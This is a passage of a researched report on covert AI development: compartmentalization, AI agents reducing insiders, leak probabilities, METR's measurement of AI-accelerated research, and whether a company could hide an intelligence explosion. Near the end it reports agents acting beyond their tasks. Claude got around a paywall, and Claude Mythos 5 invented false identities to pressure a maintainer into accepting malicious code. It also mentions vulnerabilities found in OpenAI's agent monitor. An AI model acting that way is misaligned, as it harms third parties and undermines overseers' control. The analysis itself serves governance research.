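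They propose to restrict new algorithms and have most lawful progress come from adding chips, because a covert project could use published techniques but not the computing power in an inspected data center. They would also like to encourage techniques that work only at large scale, which a small hidden project couldn't use. The drawback is that the world ends up with far more chips. Tom Davidson, another researcher who studies AI-driven takeoffs, calls them "dry tinder", because countries could quickly turn them to dangerous research if the agreement broke down.

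Some of Plan A's critics would rather keep new algorithms secret. One suggested giving only researchers with security clearances access to advanced AI knowledge, with American and Chinese officials constantly present in each other's laboratories. This would leave less for outsiders to copy. But as another participant pointed out, both governments would then know about any very efficient method the laboratories discovered, and each could secretly use it. The AI Futures Project also worries that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

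A hidden project could gain even more from theft than from published research, especially if it stole a finished model's weights, because the model could then help with further research. In Plan A, the two countries keep their most advanced development paused until they are confident they can prevent such thefts. The AI Futures Project also considers distillation an unsolved problem and has asked for better ways to limit how much a covert project could gain from it.

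A covert project that relied on copying its rivals' results would stay behind them as long as they kept advancing. During a complete pause, it could catch up by copying their existing results, but it would then have nothing left to copy. Any further progress would have to come from its own staff and chips, and compartmentalization and scarce computing would slow the project again.

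## How AI agents that do research change the cost of secrecy

Secret programs withhold information from their own staff because people can talk. If AI agents do the research, a project needs fewer people, and it can tell an agent everything without adding to the number of people who might leak. By late 2026, AI was speeding up research inside at least one leading company, but not enough to replace a project's scientists.

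### Why agents could make compartments cheaper

When a team of engineers lacks a skill, it has to hire or borrow someone, vet that person and explain the project. A team that uses agents can start another copy of an agent and give it the project's full records, including failed experiments, so each compartment can do more of its own work. Suppose agents cut the share of work that needs another compartment from 20% to 5%, and this work still takes three times as long. By the estimate in the previous section, the project would take 1.1 times as long as it would without compartments, instead of 1.4.

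Agents could also carry answers between compartments. In RAND's example, Dr. Chen could not read the training team's recipe, and the researcher who wrote her summary probably didn't know what data her team was about to buy. An agent could read both teams' files inside a sealed building, notice that the recipe works badly with that data, and send out one sentence telling her team to buy different data. The company could then erase the agent's memory of the exchange, and no person would have seen both sets of files.

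The 2025 essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* develops this argument furthest. It describes a hypothetical researcher on a secret military project in North Korea who cannot leave for years, takes frequent lie detector tests and suspects the news from other parts of the project is fake. Such measures are expensive and make people work badly. They cost little with agents, because a company can record everything an agent reads and writes and erase its memory at will.

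The essay proposes that a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. The company would move junior staff to other projects, because many sudden departures might attract attention. Those who stayed would get AI assistants with wider access than their own, so an assistant could use a secret to finish a task without revealing it. One reviewer doubted that companies would ignore their employees' wishes like this, or change how they work so quickly.

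Feynman's soldiers at Los Alamos worked faster after they learned what their calculations were for. AI agents may also need to know the purpose of their work to do it well, and telling them is safer than telling people, as long as the agents don't act on the information in unintended ways.

### How much AI already speeds up research

The best measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing and headcount. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would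 not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

Most of the public evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

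METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". A covert project in late 2026 would therefore still have needed skilled people who understood what they were building.

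A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through better techniques as well as more training computing, so if only the techniques speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding techniques takes both labor and computing for experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace of discovery is proportional to

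√(labor × experiment computing)

and labor has to become four to nine times as productive, since that is the square of two to three. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the increase in labor is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelvefold.

Under the same formula, if compartments made people's work take 1.4 times as long but didn't affect computing, discovery would slow by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.2. The loss would be larger if separated teams wasted computing by repeating each other's experiments.

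Earlier measurements varied widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and describes agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. According to The Decoder, the company admits that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent said the company's Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive.

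In February, METR (2026) reported much smaller gains from an experiment outside the companies. Open-source programmers who had taken part in an earlier trial finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and new participants in about 4% less. Either result could have been chance, and METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the experiment lost some of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. The participants also used older models than those inside Anthropic in October.

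These studies compare people using AI with the same or similar people without it, not divided teams with open ones. They show that agents can do more of the work, but not that compartments now do less harm. METR saw details of the bottlenecks in Anthropic's research, which might have shown how much agents still depend on computing or on people. Anthropic removed those details from the public version, along with most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers catch up.

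### A forecast of fewer insiders

In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted how many people would know a leading company's recent secrets as AI took over more of its research. The forecast is part of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project. Dean counts employees who are allowed to see more than a tenth, or about a page, of the most useful 20 kilobytes of secrets from the past month.

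| Date | Insiders at the leading US company | Of these, leaking to China | Insiders at the leading Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 200 |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 1,000 |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 400 |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 300 |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The large fall at the American company comes in 2027, so nobody can test it yet, but some of Dean's assumptions can be compared with events. The most important is that AI will have automated nearly all of the research. Otherwise, a company that cut off 90% of its insiders would lose most of its researchers' work.

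The forecasters have changed their minds about this twice in a year. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Dean, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

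Others expect full automation much later. The researcher Ege Erdil, who debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in November, has a median date of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through such a rapid acceleration, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If Erdil is right, companies that want to keep their secrets among 100 people will have to give up a lot of research for years.

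Dean also assumed that China would steal a model in early 2027 and that the US government would then help a company divide its staff. The government intervened earlier and for a different reason when the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine cryptography research to a small team. That request was narrower than Dean's forecast, which covers a company's most valuable secrets in general.

Companies also started dividing their staff into compartments before AI could do most of the work. Dean expected the leading American companies to make few significant changes to office and employee security through 2026, but OpenAI was already using tents for o1 in 2024. It therefore had to accept the drawbacks of compartments while it still depended on human researchers. It is unknown whether its measures would meet Dean's standard of stopping a well-funded thief.

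### The arithmetic of leaks

If *n* people know a secret, and each independently has a chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses *p* = 0.001, or one in a thousand, as an illustration, since nobody knows the real rate.

| People who know | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years | Chance in one year if leaks cluster |
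|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 86% | More than 99% | 26% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 7% |

In this formula, the chance of a leak depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. Two hundred people keeping a secret for ten years are as likely to leak it as 2,000 people keeping it for one. Agents that halve the length of a project therefore reduce the chance of a leak as much as agents that replace half its staff.

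But people's decisions to leak are probably not independent. In the last column, each person's chance of leaking is only 0.01% in nine years out of ten, but rises to 0.91% in the tenth, when something outrages the whole staff. The average is still 0.1%. A leak in any given year is less likely than if the decisions were independent, because leaks bunch together in the bad years, but cutting the staff from 2,000 to 200 also reduces the risk by much less. A covert project could easily have a bad year, for example if its staff discovered that the work was illegal.

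The value of *p* would also change as the group got smaller. Managers would presumably keep the people they trusted most, which would lower it. Foreign spies would concentrate on those who remained, which would raise it, and each of these people would know more. Fear also affects *p*. If one in a thousand of the 65,000 people in the Soviet biological weapons program had exposed it each year, the program would have had about 65 leaks a year, yet its first defector left after almost 17 years.

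In a January 2025 poll that Dean cites, ten participants in an AI security session gave a 51% chance that 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even after careful selection. If the risks were independent, each researcher would have about a 0.36% chance of being compromised, and a group of 100 would have about a 30% chance of including at least one such person. On those numbers, Dean's forecast of none by the end of 2027 is the most likely outcome, but far from certain. The poll is tiny, and it covers spying for a rival, not disclosures to inspectors or the press.

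If a company cut the number of people with access to its secrets from 2,000 to 200, the other 1,800 would still remember its older secrets, and rivals could hire some of them. For a company guarding techniques, this problem shrinks as the techniques go out of date. But a covert project's main secret is that it exists, and that doesn't go out of date while the project is running.

Strict security can also drive away people a project needs. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws lessons for AI from atomic spying, warns that measures against spies can backfire if they push scientists out of conscientious projects. AI agents would make those scientists easier to replace, but some who leave might be the most likely to object to a dangerous experiment.

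### Agents still need chips

A project that replaces people with agents becomes more dependent on computing, because the agents run on chips too. If a project loses nine-tenths of its computing while its human researchers keep working at full strength, Cotra's formula implies that discovery slows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If agents do all the work, the project also loses nine-tenths of its labor, and discovery slows by a factor of ten. These estimates leave out any recovery from better software that lets the remaining chips do more.

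So automation could make compartments hurt a secret program less and a shortage of chips hurt it more. That would help a large company hiding forbidden work in its own data centers much more than a state with a small store of smuggled chips. Agents also speed up any rivals who are still working.

Agents could also make large-scale tests a tighter bottleneck. They can suggest ideas and run small experiments much faster than people can, but a project with enough chips for only one large test gains little from having a thousand promising ideas instead of ten. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up further over the next year. But Anthropic has far more computing power than a hidden project probably would.

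### Agents can leak and make mistakes

An assistant with wider access than its user can reveal a secret through its answers. If it keeps rejecting one kind of data, for example, a curious engineer may work out why. Wider access also weakens the protection of compartments, since a spy who gains control of the assistant can reach whatever it can read. A company could give each compartment its own agents, but would then lose the benefit of an agent that can use information from more than one.

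The agents' notes create a similar trade-off. Unlike the ideas people carry home in their heads, agents' ideas are in files on servers, which a company can lock up. But a thief who breaks in gets a complete and accurate record, and the most valuable parts may be very short. Dean's strictest standard for protecting algorithmic secrets allows no more than one kilobyte a month to escape, or about half a page.

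Agents sometimes do things nobody asked for, which could expose a covert project. Bot Mutiny reports that during an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude requested an access token and got around a paywall to collect public vote counts in Georgia. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. A company can apologize for incidents like these, but a hidden project might have to explain who was running the agent.

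A covert project could cut its agents off from the internet, but it would still need people to notice when they went wrong. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems. The covert project couldn't safely invite outsiders to run such a test, and its small staff would have many agents to watch.

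Having more agents doesn't solve this, because copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Approval from a thousand copies is much weaker evidence that an experiment is sound than separate approval from a thousand people. Copies that share all their notes may also settle early on one approach, as the fully connected groups did in the Montpellier experiment. A project could reduce this risk by separating its agents, starting them on different methods and letting them compare results later. This is far easier with agents than with people, who have friends in other groups and dislike being moved around.

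Hidden models also get no feedback from ordinary users, who find faults that developers miss and supply examples of the tasks people want done. The essay on secret intelligence explosions lists this among the objections to its own argument and calls it reasonable but not decisive. A company that used its best models mainly for research might manage without outside users on tasks like writing faster code, where tests can check the result. It would have more trouble with a model meant to deal with the outside world.

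### Could a company hide the acceleration?

An "intelligence explosion" is an AI-driven takeoff in which AI surpasses human ability in every important field. The essay calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". It lists several possible motives for secrecy: companies might want rivals to relax, fear that their government would take control of the project, or worry that a foreign state would steal a model and catch up quickly.

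Its answers to the practical objections are uneven. Satellites can see large data centers, but a building that runs research agents looks much like one that serves customers, and a company would have built most of its data centers before the acceleration began. This answer works for a company whose data centers are already public, but it would not help a project under an agreement like Plan A, where inspectors check what the chips are doing.

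Funding is a harder problem for a secret project. The essay gives a rough guess of $10 billion to $100 billion for the cost, within a much wider plausible range, and suggests that a company could raise the money by continuing to sell weaker models or by supplying special ones to trading firms. It compares this cost with those of privately funded projects such as the Channel Tunnel, which cost about $21 billion in today's money. Unlike the tunnel's investors, who knew what they were paying for, investors in a secret project would have to trust the company or learn the secret.

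A reader of the essay thought that competition would make any one company's lead less valuable, since cheap models can do much of what expensive ones do. The reader also pointed out that if only one or two companies could achieve such an acceleration, governments would know which ones to watch.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump, with no lasting change in pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added models that Anthropic had not released. A company that stopped releasing its best models could therefore hide a doubling of its pace, without hiding any buildings, from anyone who relied on public test scores.

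Anthropic's public account also differed from its private one. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that it had already passed two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

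If experts with access to the data can't agree on whether a threshold has been crossed, an employee would have trouble proving to the public that it has. The essay's writer expects that if a lone researcher claimed the AI could massively speed up research, people would dismiss the claim as more hype. In the discussion below the essay, a reader suggested that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of a model doing research by itself or a large set of internal messages. The writer then became somewhat more optimistic that employees could convince people. Another reader worried that a company could stage false alarms so that nobody would believe a true one.

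People believed METR's findings, and the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days because of them. But METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the company's permission, and Anthropic still decided which evidence to publish. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the unpublished evidence. A government could subpoena a company this way only if it already knew the company was accelerating. It would first have to find a covert project, and a project with fewer workers has fewer people who could reveal it.
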